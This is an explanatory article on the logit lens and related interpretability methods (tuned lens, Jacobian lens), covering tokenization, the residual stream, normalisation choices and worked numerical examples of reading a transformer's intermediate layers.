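# The logit lens: reading a language model's intermediate layers, from single tokens to phrases

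## How does a language model turn text into a next-token probability?

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next unit of text, or token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Only the top layer's output is turned into a prediction. The layers below it produce long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, have developed several ways to examine these numbers. One of the simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer, though the results can mislead.

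*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" as an example. In its illustration, the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44 as the next word, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. These probabilities add up to 1, so we can treat them here as a complete distribution over a four-word vocabulary, though real vocabularies are far larger.

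### Tokens

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, often a word or a piece of a word.

Byte-pair encoding, one of the two widely used methods for building a vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, merges them into a new unit, and repeats. *Words and Tokens*, a chapter of the same textbook, applies this to the ten letters A B D C A B E C A B. The pair A B occurs three times, so AB becomes a unit, and the next merge joins C and AB into CAB. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, the vocabulary has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries.

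Frequent strings therefore end up as single tokens, whatever their length, and rare ones stay in pieces. The example vocabulary in the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course, has one token for *undoubtedly* but none for the shorter *bestest*, which the tokenizer builds from parts. Names are often split into several tokens. *Colosseum* takes four in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Capitalization can also change the number of tokens. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o uses one token for *anyhow* after a space but two for *Anyhow* at the start of a sentence.

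Tokenizers usually split words in other languages into more pieces than English words, because English dominates the text from which the vocabulary comes. *Words and Tokens* compares a sentence from a recipe in two languages. The English version has 14 words, and none of them are split. The Spanish version has 16 words and takes 33 tokens, with *hondo* ("deep") split into *h* and *ondo*.

Each of the five words in "So long and thanks for" is one token, so the phrase raises none of these problems. But the network gives probabilities only to tokens, so finding the probability of a name or a Spanish word that spans several tokens takes extra work.

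### Layers and the residual stream

The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers, as the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Some models add a second vector to mark the token's position in the text, while others add position information later, during attention. Either way, five tokens produce five vectors, and the model then runs five columns of computation side by side.

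Each layer does two things to each column. An attention step brings in information from other positions. A feedforward step (also known as an MLP) then transforms the vector at each position without reference to the others. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it to what was already there:

h ← h + Attention(norm(h), and the same for earlier positions)

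h ← h + Feedforward(norm(h))

Here h is the vector at one position, and "norm" is a rescaling that the model also applies at the output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Its value at position t after layer ℓ is a hidden state, written h(ℓ, t). The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so the five-token prompt produces 240 hidden states in addition to the five embeddings.

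Because layers only add, a later layer can remove something only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove what earlier ones added in this way. So the contents of a middle layer may not last to the final layer.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For the position of *thanks*, the model computes a "query" vector from the hidden state there and compares it with a "key" vector from each position it may use. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of "value" vectors from the same positions. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

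In the language models discussed here, attention is causal, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The position of *thanks* can draw on *So*, *long*, *and* and *thanks*, but not on *for*. The software enforces this with a mask that sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their attention weights become zero. Without the mask, training would be pointless because, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) remark in an earlier draft of the textbook, guessing the next word is easy if you already have it. The mask also means that the hidden states above *thanks* are the same whether the prompt stops there or continues.

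The state at position t is used to predict token t+1. The column above *thanks* ends in a distribution over what comes after *thanks*, even though the prompt already contains that token. One run over five tokens thus yields five predictions, of which only the last is needed to continue the text. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for thirteen philosophy graduate students, the idea that the model predicts at every position, rather than only at the end, confused participants. Training uses all the positions, adjusting the network's weights so that each final distribution puts more probability on the token that actually comes next.

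This is the usual design, with one residual stream per position, but some recent models have several. The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe "hyper-connections", in which the state at each position is a set of parallel vectors (four in Motif 3). Learned weights combine these into one vector for a layer to work on, then distribute the layer's output back across the streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

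### From the last hidden state to a distribution

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction, divides by the root mean square, then applies a learned gain; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as slightly faster with no loss of quality. For example, the vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so before the learned adjustments LayerNorm gives (1, −1). RMSNorm divides by √5, about 2.24, and gives (1.34, 0.45). The vector (6, 2) would give the same results, because both methods discard the vector's overall scale. This matters because that scale can change a good deal from one layer to another.

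Models differ in where they put the other normalisations. The formulas above normalise the input to each attention and feedforward step, but OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise after the step instead, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide* is therefore too broad when it describes all modern models as normalising the input.

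The model then uses the unembedding matrix, which has one column of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the normalised vector by each column, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's score, called its logit. In the largest GPT-2, this step turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into 50,257 logits.

Elhage and colleagues caution that the unembedding, despite its name, should not be read as undoing the embedding. They consider a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can use only the current token, so it does best by predicting which tokens tend to come next, as *Obama* often follows *Barack*. Returning the input token would be useless. Many models nevertheless use the same numbers for both matrices, with rows and columns swapped, a practice known as weight tying.

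Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Logits of 1.70, 1.42, 0.63 and 0 for *all*, *the*, *your* and *that* would produce the textbook's probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

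With L for the last layer and W for the unembedding matrix, the whole output step at position t fits on a line:

distribution over token t+1 = softmax(norm(h(L, t)) · W)

To generate text, the software picks the most probable token or draws one at random from this distribution, then appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

### Describing a distribution

A distribution over 50,257 tokens is too much to look at, so researchers reduce it to a few numbers.

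The most direct measure of a prediction is the probability of one token of interest, such as 0.44 for *all*. Researchers more often report its natural logarithm, the log probability, which is −0.82 for *all* and −2.53 for *that*. The unit is the nat; logarithms to base 2 would give bits. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and there is no lower limit. The training loss at each position is the negative log probability of the true next token.

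A token's rank is its position when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable, so *your* has rank 3. Rank is a coarse measure, but it sometimes shows changes that are hard to see in the probability. In a large vocabulary, a token can climb from rank 20,000 to rank 10 while its probability stays close to zero.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is the average of −log p, with each token counting in proportion to its probability:

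H = −Σ p log p

The entropy over the four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for" is 1.21 nats. An even split, 0.25 each, would give the maximum for four words, 1.39, and certainty would give 0. After *all* is added to the prompt, the textbook's next distribution is 0.77 for *the*, 0.17 for *your*, 0.04 for *our* and 0.02 for *of*. The entropy drops to 0.71 because there is now a clear favourite.

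To compare two distributions P and Q over the same vocabulary, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours. With the original four-word distribution as P and the even split as Q, it is 0.17 nats. With the two swapped, it is 0.20 nats, so a reported figure means little unless the order is given. Nostalgebraist ran into this issue when plotting the divergence between intermediate and final distributions. After a commenter objected, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* explaining that KL divergence is not a distance, so a falling curve does not show movement from one point to another in some space.

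### The probability of more than one token

For a sequence of tokens, the chain rule of probability gives the answer:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it, which is what a language model computes. The probability that "So long and thanks for" continues with *all the* is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent.

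Products of probabilities shrink quickly. Jurafsky and Martin calculate the probability of the sentence *I want English food* with a model that conditions each word only on the word before it, and the product of just five factors is 0.000031. For a long text, a computer would round the product to zero. Adding log probabilities avoids this problem. The sum for *all the* is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08 nats, the logarithm of 0.34.

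The chain rule also gives the probability of a word that the tokenizer has split. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits *Colosseum* into four tokens, so the word's probability is a product of four factors. The distribution at the position before the word gives only the first factor, the probability of the first token. The distribution at the next position, computed after the first token is added to the text, gives the second factor, and so on.

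### One width from bottom to top

A layer can add its output to the residual stream only if the two vectors have the same length. Designers therefore keep the stream the same length throughout the model, which also lets them stack any number of layers. The length is 4,096 numbers across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and 16,384 across all 126 layers of the 405B version. In the largest GPT-2, the unembedding matrix takes a vector of 1,600 numbers, so it can be applied to the hidden state after layer 12 as well as after layer 48, the last layer.

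## How does the logit lens read a middle layer, and why does it work at all?

The logit lens takes the hidden state after any layer, skips the layers above it, and applies the model's own output step:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ at one position, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, now with one row per token instead of one column. p_ℓ is a distribution over the whole vocabulary. It is the model's actual prediction when ℓ is the last layer, and otherwise the prediction of a truncated model in which the output step directly follows layer ℓ.

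The method needs no training. A researcher runs the model once on a text and saves the hidden state after every layer at every position. A few lines of code then normalise each saved state, multiply it by each row of W_U to get one logit per token, and apply the softmax. The reading is either the whole distribution or a ranked list of its top tokens. As *PatchLens* describes, researchers usually show the readings in a heatmap, with layers along one axis and positions along the other. Each cell contains the most probable token and one number, such as the token's probability or the distribution's entropy.

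### A worked example

Suppose a model has three layers, hidden states of two numbers each, and a vocabulary of three tokens: *Paris*, *Rome* and *city*. Their rows in the unembedding matrix are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The model uses RMS normalisation with a learned gain of 1 for both entries, so the gain has no effect.

After the second layer, the state at the last position is (3, 1). Normalisation divides it by √5 and gives (1.34, 0.45). The logit for *Paris* is 2 × 1.34 + 0 × 0.45 = 2.68. In the same way, *Rome* gets 0.89 and *city* gets 1.79, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.63, 0.11 and 0.26. Here are the readings for all three layers:

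| Layer | Hidden state | After normalisation | Paris | Rome | city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 3 | (6, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The first state favours no token. *Paris* leads after the second layer, and the third row is the model's real output.

### The 2020 post

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced and named the method in *interpreting GPT*. The post applies the lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processes part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. Three displays show, for each layer, the top token at each position, the rank that layer gives to the full model's top token, and the KL divergence between that layer's distribution and the final one.

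In the very early layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses, though some positions skipped a stage. Many of the wrong guesses were sensible. After "GPT-3, an", some layers ranked *enormous* or *massive* highly. The tokenizer had split *autoregressive* after *aut*, and there the lens first gave *oreceptor*, as in *autoreceptor*, then the correct *oregressive* in later layers. After "model with 175", a middle layer's top token was *million*. The text continues with *billion*, but the model's final prediction was a comma, so the middle layer was arguably closer.

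The middle layers look better when the display shows the rank of the model's eventual choice rather than only the top tokens. By the middle of the network, that choice was usually already near the top of the list, even where another token was still first.

In one example, however, the correct word ranked poorly until the very last layers. Nostalgebraist gave the model a text that begins by explaining what people sometimes mean when they "say plasma", then starts a second sentence with the same words. The model correctly predicted *plasma* after the second "say". The late rise is odd, because the model could copy the word from the first sentence. The information must have been somewhere in the network, but the lens did not show it at that position until the end.

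Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had used a similar method a few months earlier. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, they applied BERT's output layer to all of the model's hidden layers. BERT is a transformer that reads text in both directions and learns to fill in missing tokens. In most of the versions they tested, the output layer recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers, although it had been trained only on the final layer's states.

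### What happens to the input token?

In GPT-2, by contrast, the early readings almost never looked like the input. GPT-2 must turn the token at position t into a prediction of token t+1, whereas BERT's output at each position is the token that belongs there, so a BERT state that still resembles the input is already close to the right answer.

On the KL plot, the input seemed to vanish after a single layer, and the distribution then moved smoothly toward the final one. The speed of the change surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected the layers to shift gradually from looking like the input to looking like the output.

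Gurkenglas's objection that KL divergence is not a distance mattered here because the plot compared every layer with the final output. Two distributions can both be far from a third without being far from each other, and Gurkenglas pointed out that a middle layer might be close to both the input and the output. Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. The new plot also had a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

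Some tokens lasted much better than others. The first *plasma* in the example above stayed strikingly high, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them. But nostalgebraist acknowledged that the pieces of *GPT* in the other passage did not last well. Three commas in that passage also followed different paths.

One likely reason for the early jump is that GPT-2 uses the same numbers for its embedding and unembedding matrices. If a token's embedding stays in the residual stream unchanged, it raises the logit of that same token, but a token is rarely followed by itself. *Copy Suppression* (2023), which studies the smallest GPT-2, treats the output of the first feedforward step, rather than the embedding matrix, as later layers' source for the input token. In one test, the researchers subtracted the original embedding from the residual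 stream just after that step. The model's average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers did not depend on the original embedding.

Shared matrices cannot be the whole reason, because Google's Gemma-2-2B also shares them and its early layers do resemble the input. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to a passage about the Fourier transform. Up to layer 6, the top token was mostly the input token. The middle layers often gave fragments of computer code, such as *AddTagHelper*, and from layer 21 to layer 26 the top token was mostly the next token or something close to it in meaning. Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, they also counted how often the input token and the next token were among the top five. The switch from the input token to the next token came at around layer 17.

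That is much closer to what nostalgebraist had expected. Lys and colleagues found similar switches at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, using measures of vector similarity. The quick loss of the input therefore seems to be specific to GPT-2 rather than common to language models in general.

### Why can one output step read many layers?

Training fits the unembedding matrix only to final-layer states, so it is not obvious why the matrix should give meaningful results on states from earlier layers. *interpreting GPT* offers a two-part explanation.

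The first is the residual stream, in which the final state is an earlier state plus everything that the later layers add:

h_L = h_ℓ + (output of layer ℓ+1) + … + (output of layer L)

The lens leaves out everything after h_ℓ, so in effect, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) puts it, the method assumes that the remaining layers contribute nothing. This assumption is false, but we can see from the formula that it does little harm when the later layers mostly strengthen what is already in the state, because the early reading will then resemble the final one. The two readings will differ if the later layers add a great deal that is new or cancel what is there.

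The second part is weight decay, a common training method that pulls every weight toward zero. It works almost like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If one layer makes a change of size 2, the penalty is 4, but if two layers each make a change of size 1, it is only 2. Training should therefore favour many small changes over a few large ones. On this account, the network keeps the same coordinates, or basis, from layer to layer and approaches its prediction gradually.

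Residual connections and layer normalisation don't guarantee that the lens will work. Kao and colleagues raised this problem for BERT before the logit lens post appeared. BERT's base and large versions have both features, but their output layers differ greatly in how well they recover the input from the early layers, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference.

#### The rotation test

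Nostalgebraist also described a network on which the lens would fail. Suppose every layer first rotates its input vector arbitrarily. A rotation loses no information, so later layers can compensate for it and the network can compute the same function. But the intermediate states will no longer line up with the unembedding matrix.

In the three-token model, rotating the second state, (3, 1), by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3). The lens now favours the wrong city, with *Rome* at 0.84 and *Paris* at 0.02. If the third layer rotates the vector back before its usual computation, the model still ends at (6, 0), with *Paris* at 0.77.

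*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) works out the exact conditions for such changes, in order to make models smaller. It proves that applying a single rotation throughout a transformer with RMS normalisation leaves its output unchanged, as long as the weights that read from the residual stream, including the unembedding matrix, compensate for it. Such a rotation would not affect the lens's readings, because the unembedding matrix rotates with the states.

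Using a different rotation at each layer also leaves the output unchanged, but it requires an extra matrix in every residual connection to convert the old vector to the new coordinates. Ordinary transformers have no such matrix. The connection copies the vector as it is, so a layer could rotate it only by adding the difference between the rotated vector and the old one. For a 90-degree turn, that difference is about 1.4 times as long as the vector. The test therefore supports the first part of the explanation, that the lens depends on a shared basis and residual connections make it hard for a network to change that basis between layers.

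However, real networks do not keep all information in the same directions from layer to layer. Ashkboos and colleagues planned to use one rotation for the whole model, chosen so that they could delete the directions in which the states varied least. But the states at different blocks were not aligned, so they had to use a separate rotation for each block.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tested more directly whether a network rotates its answer into place or adds it. He trained nine 12-layer models of the same design as the smallest GPT-2, five of them successfully. He then looked for the rotation that best turned the states at layer 8 into those at layer 11. It accounted for only 38% of the change. The states also became 1.74 times as long, and a rotation cannot change length. He concluded that the network adds the answer along the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. The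 content that has little effect on the matrix's output did rotate, by about 29 degrees per layer.

That suggests the shared-basis explanation holds for the prediction but not for much of the rest of the state. The results also cast doubt on the idea that the model builds its prediction in many small steps. Although Oskin trained with weight decay, the last few feedforward steps still supplied almost all of the answer. On average, the model's final choice reached the top of the lens's ranking and stayed there only at layer 9.2 of 12. At 39% of positions, this happened at the last layer. These models are small, with a quarter as many layers as the GPT-2 in the 2020 post, and larger ones may well build the answer more evenly across layers.

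Oskin also tried training models to be readable by penalising the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the final prediction. The stronger the penalty, the worse the models became at predicting text. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 0.271 to 0.142 at the strongest setting. Penalising the angle between the logits instead left the scores close to normal, but only because the attention and feedforward steps added enormous contributions that nearly cancelled each other out. Readable middle layers seem to be a by-product of how these networks work rather than something that training for next-token prediction requires.

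### Choices that change a reading

Researchers compute the logit lens in different ways, and seemingly minor differences can change the probabilities and sometimes the top token.

#### Normalisation and its learned gain

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) includes the final normalisation in its definition of the lens, as the formula above does. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the logits as W_U h, without normalisation. In the three-token model, leaving out the normalisation changes the readings for *Paris* from 0.33, 0.63 and 0.77 to 0.33, 0.87 and 0.998. The last reading should match the model's real output, which is 0.77. Hidden states tend to grow as layers add to them, so without normalisation the later readings can put far too much probability on the top token.

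In this example, the order of the tokens stays the same because RMS normalisation with a gain of 1 only divides the vector by a positive number. A learned gain can change the order. If the gain were 1 for the first entry and 2 for the second, the state after layer 1 would become (1, 2), and the lens would give *Rome* 0.67 and *Paris* 0.09 instead of a three-way tie. The readings in *interpreting GPT* come from states after normalisation but before the learned gain and offset.

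Leaving out the gain is harmless if the software has already multiplied it into the unembedding matrix. Ashkboos and colleagues show how to do this, and how to move the subtraction of the mean into earlier weights, without changing the model's output. The experiments in *Copy Suppression* use a normalisation step that neither centres the vector nor applies a gain. But if someone combines the modified unembedding matrix with the original normalisation, the gain is applied twice. The same can happen if the software returns the last hidden state already normalised and someone normalises it again.

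Comparing the last layer's reading with the model's real output catches most of these mistakes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the final normalisation exactly once and confirms that the two are equal for every prompt. This shows that the code is right, but not that the readings from earlier layers are informative.

The model also has a separate normalisation before each attention and feedforward step, with its own learned gain. Katz and Belinkov applied the lens before and after one of these normalisations, in layer 15 of GPT-2 medium. The normalisation lowered the probability of function words such as *the* and *not*, and raised that of content words such as *Microsoft* and *subsidiaries*. The lens's output therefore depends on whether a study takes the state before or after the layer's own normalisation.

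#### Where in the layer to read

Researchers usually apply the logit lens to the residual stream after a whole layer, but they can also apply it at points within a layer. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), a software toolkit, records four points in each layer: after attention, in the residual stream between the attention and feedforward steps, at the feedforward output, and at the layer output. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied how models count the letters in a word. They read the residual stream just before each attention and feedforward step, so they could see which of the two had lowered the probability of the correct count.

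A model's prediction can change a lot within a single layer. In an example from Katz and Belinkov, one attention step raised the probability of *Tokyo* from below 1% to 25% as GPT-2 processed "The capital of Japan is the city of". A reading taken only at the end of the layer would have shown the rise, but not that it came from the attention step.

We can also apply the lens to what a step adds to the residual stream, rather than to the stream itself, but the results need a different interpretation. In another of Katz and Belinkov's examples, the smallest GPT-2 had to complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. The output of the attention step in layer 10, taken alone, had *John* as its top token and gave *Mary* only about 2%. After the model added this output to the residual stream, the lens reading of the stream gave *Mary* almost 93%. The stream already favoured *Mary* before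 the addition, and a reading of the addition alone leaves that out.

Normalisation makes such readings even harder to interpret, because it discards the size of the addition. In the three-token model, the second layer adds (2, 0), which the lens reads as *Paris* with a probability of 0.77. The lens would give the same reading for (0.02, 0), although adding that vector to the residual stream would change almost nothing.

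The lens accepts any vector of the right length. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, use it on the vectors that make up gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. But a vector of random numbers would also produce a ranked list of tokens, so the list alone is not evidence that the vector encodes those tokens.

#### Caps on logits

Some models alter their logits before the softmax. Gemma-2 passes each final logit z through the function 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes. Small logits hardly change, but larger ones move closer together. If two tokens have logits of 30 and 20, the function changes them to 22.8 and 17.5, which reduces the first token's probability from about 22,000 times the second's to about 210 times.

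The cap never changes the order of the tokens, so a study that reports only ranks or top tokens can ignore it. It does change probabilities, entropies and KL divergences, and the effect can be large. *Whose Effect Is It?* used a first-order approximation of the output step to predict the effects of editing hidden states. Its predictions were off by a median of 28% for Gemma-2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% for models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most of the difference.

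## Where does the logit lens fail, and what do fitted corrections change?

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In 2021, nostalgebraist reported that it recovered little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models with a similar design. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured where the method goes wrong and proposed the tuned lens, which applies a fitted correction to each layer's state before the output step. A newer correction, the Jacobian lens, is meant to detect something else, and the two can give quite different readings of the same hidden state.

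### What goes wrong

In one example, Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. The lens's top tokens made little sense before layer 21 of 32, even though nostalgebraist had already modified the lens for GPT-Neo by passing each state through the model's last layer before the output step.

The lens has a different problem with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the input token. Lys and colleagues found that the input token also leads in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B. A top token can therefore reflect the model's input in one layer and its upcoming output in another, and we can't tell which from the reading alone.

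The problem persists in newer models. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) covers eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. In the two with 32 billion parameters, the logit lens almost never ranked the model's final prediction near the top before the late layers.

The lens can be biased even when its readings look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distributions and the model's final distributions over all positions in a large body of text. With an unbiased lens, a common word such as *the* would have the same average probability in both, even if the lens and the model disagreed at particular positions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Between the averaged final distributions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, it was only 0.0068 bits,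 despite the models' very different sizes.

Such a large bias makes it hard to treat the readings as a belief that the model updates from layer to layer. If a forecaster's 20% estimates always rise to 40% a day later, the forecaster should have said 40% at the start. Similarly, if a lens gives certain tokens too little probability in early layers whatever the text, their later rise reflects the lens's bias rather than how the model processes this text.

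#### Representational drift

Belrose and colleagues traced these failures to two causes. One is that the logit lens treats everything the later layers add as zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the model may depend on that vector, and a state without it is unlike anything the output step received in training.

The other cause is representational drift, meaning that the network represents the same feature differently at different layers. To measure this, they computed a covariance matrix for the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B. The matrix records how much each entry of the vector varies and which entries rise and fall together. Two entries with extreme values, which first appeared at layer 4, dominated the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased. The last layer often differed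 sharply from the ones just below it, which is a particular problem for the logit lens because it treats every state as if it came from the last layer. Ashkboos and colleagues found the same misalignment when they tried to use one rotation for a whole model.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens has one correction for each cause. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A_ℓ, which can undo a change of basis, and adds a vector b_ℓ, which can stand in for what the later layers usually add. It then applies the ordinary output step:

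p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Each layer has its own map, which is the same for every prompt and position.

In the rotation test on the three-token model, the logit lens read the rotated state (−1, 3) as *Rome*. If the matrix A_ℓ turns the vector back to (3, 1), the lens gives *Paris* 0.63 again.

But the training procedure doesn't ask for the original reading. It chooses A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution:

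minimise the average of D(final distribution ‖ p_ℓ)

In the example, the final distribution gives *Paris* a probability of 0.77, so a fitted map would do better by sending the state to (6, 0) than by restoring (3, 1).

The model's own weights stay fixed during training. Each map starts as the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They trained the maps to match the model's final distribution rather than to predict the actual next token, so that training would not push the lens to learn more than the model had.

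They also kept the model's unembedding matrix instead of learning a new one for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has about 2.6 million entries (1,600 × 1,600), whereas a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million. They found that learning a new matrix took much more training and often gave worse predictions.

#### How well did it predict?

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 10 means the predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among ten tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its bias was far smaller.

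A map fitted to one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. The drop in performance was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the idea that the maps correct for drift. Maps also worked on fine-tuned models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B did nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, with a KL divergence from the model's output at most 0.3 bits per byte higher.

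#### Does the model use what the lens uses?

A fitted lens might predict well by relying on features that the model itself ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden states whose removal changed the tuned lens's output the most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by setting each state's component along it to the average value. They then removed the same directions from the states inside the running model and measured the effect on its real output.

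At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. Even directions that barely affected the lens had a slight effect on the model, so the model uses some information that the lens misses.

A second test measured whether altering an intermediate state changed the lens's distribution and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced a state's components along them with those from another text chosen at random. The resulting changes in the lens's distribution and the model's output were more similar in later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

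These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information that affects the output, but they don't show that its top token names something present in the layer. Similarly, a forecaster can use air pressure, which affects the weather, to predict rain before it is raining.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They designed it to find concepts that a model could put into words in a suitable context, whether or not it is about to do so.

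A small change to one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at the same position. Through attention, it also alters final states at later positions. A Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of a final state per unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier state.

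The J-lens averages this matrix over prompts, over starting positions t, and over the current and later positions t′ that the change can affect:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state, we multiply it by the averaged matrix and apply the output step as usual:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix I. The residual stream copies the state forward at the same position, which contributes I to the Jacobian, and the later layers' responses to a change in that state contribute the rest. If we ignore those responses, only I remains. The state isn't copied to later positions, so it can affect them only through attention.

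#### A worked comparison

In the three-token model, the last layer takes the state from (3, 1) to (6, 0), and the J-lens reading depends on how it makes this change. Suppose first that it adds (3, −1) to every state. A small change in the state then reaches the output unaltered, so J is the identity and the J-lens gives *Paris* 0.63, the same as the logit lens. The tuned lens can learn (3, −1) as its constant b, so it gives *Paris* 0.77.

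Now suppose the layer doubles the first number and erases the second. The Jacobian does the same, so it turns (3, 1) into (6, 0), and the J-lens gives *Paris* 0.77. The J-lens therefore includes, to a first approximation, how later layers respond to the state, but leaves out whatever they add regardless of the state.

#### Why average, and why look ahead?

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects how the model uses a concept in that text. To find effects that hold more generally, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The choice of corpus can affect which language the readings are in. Their standard lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

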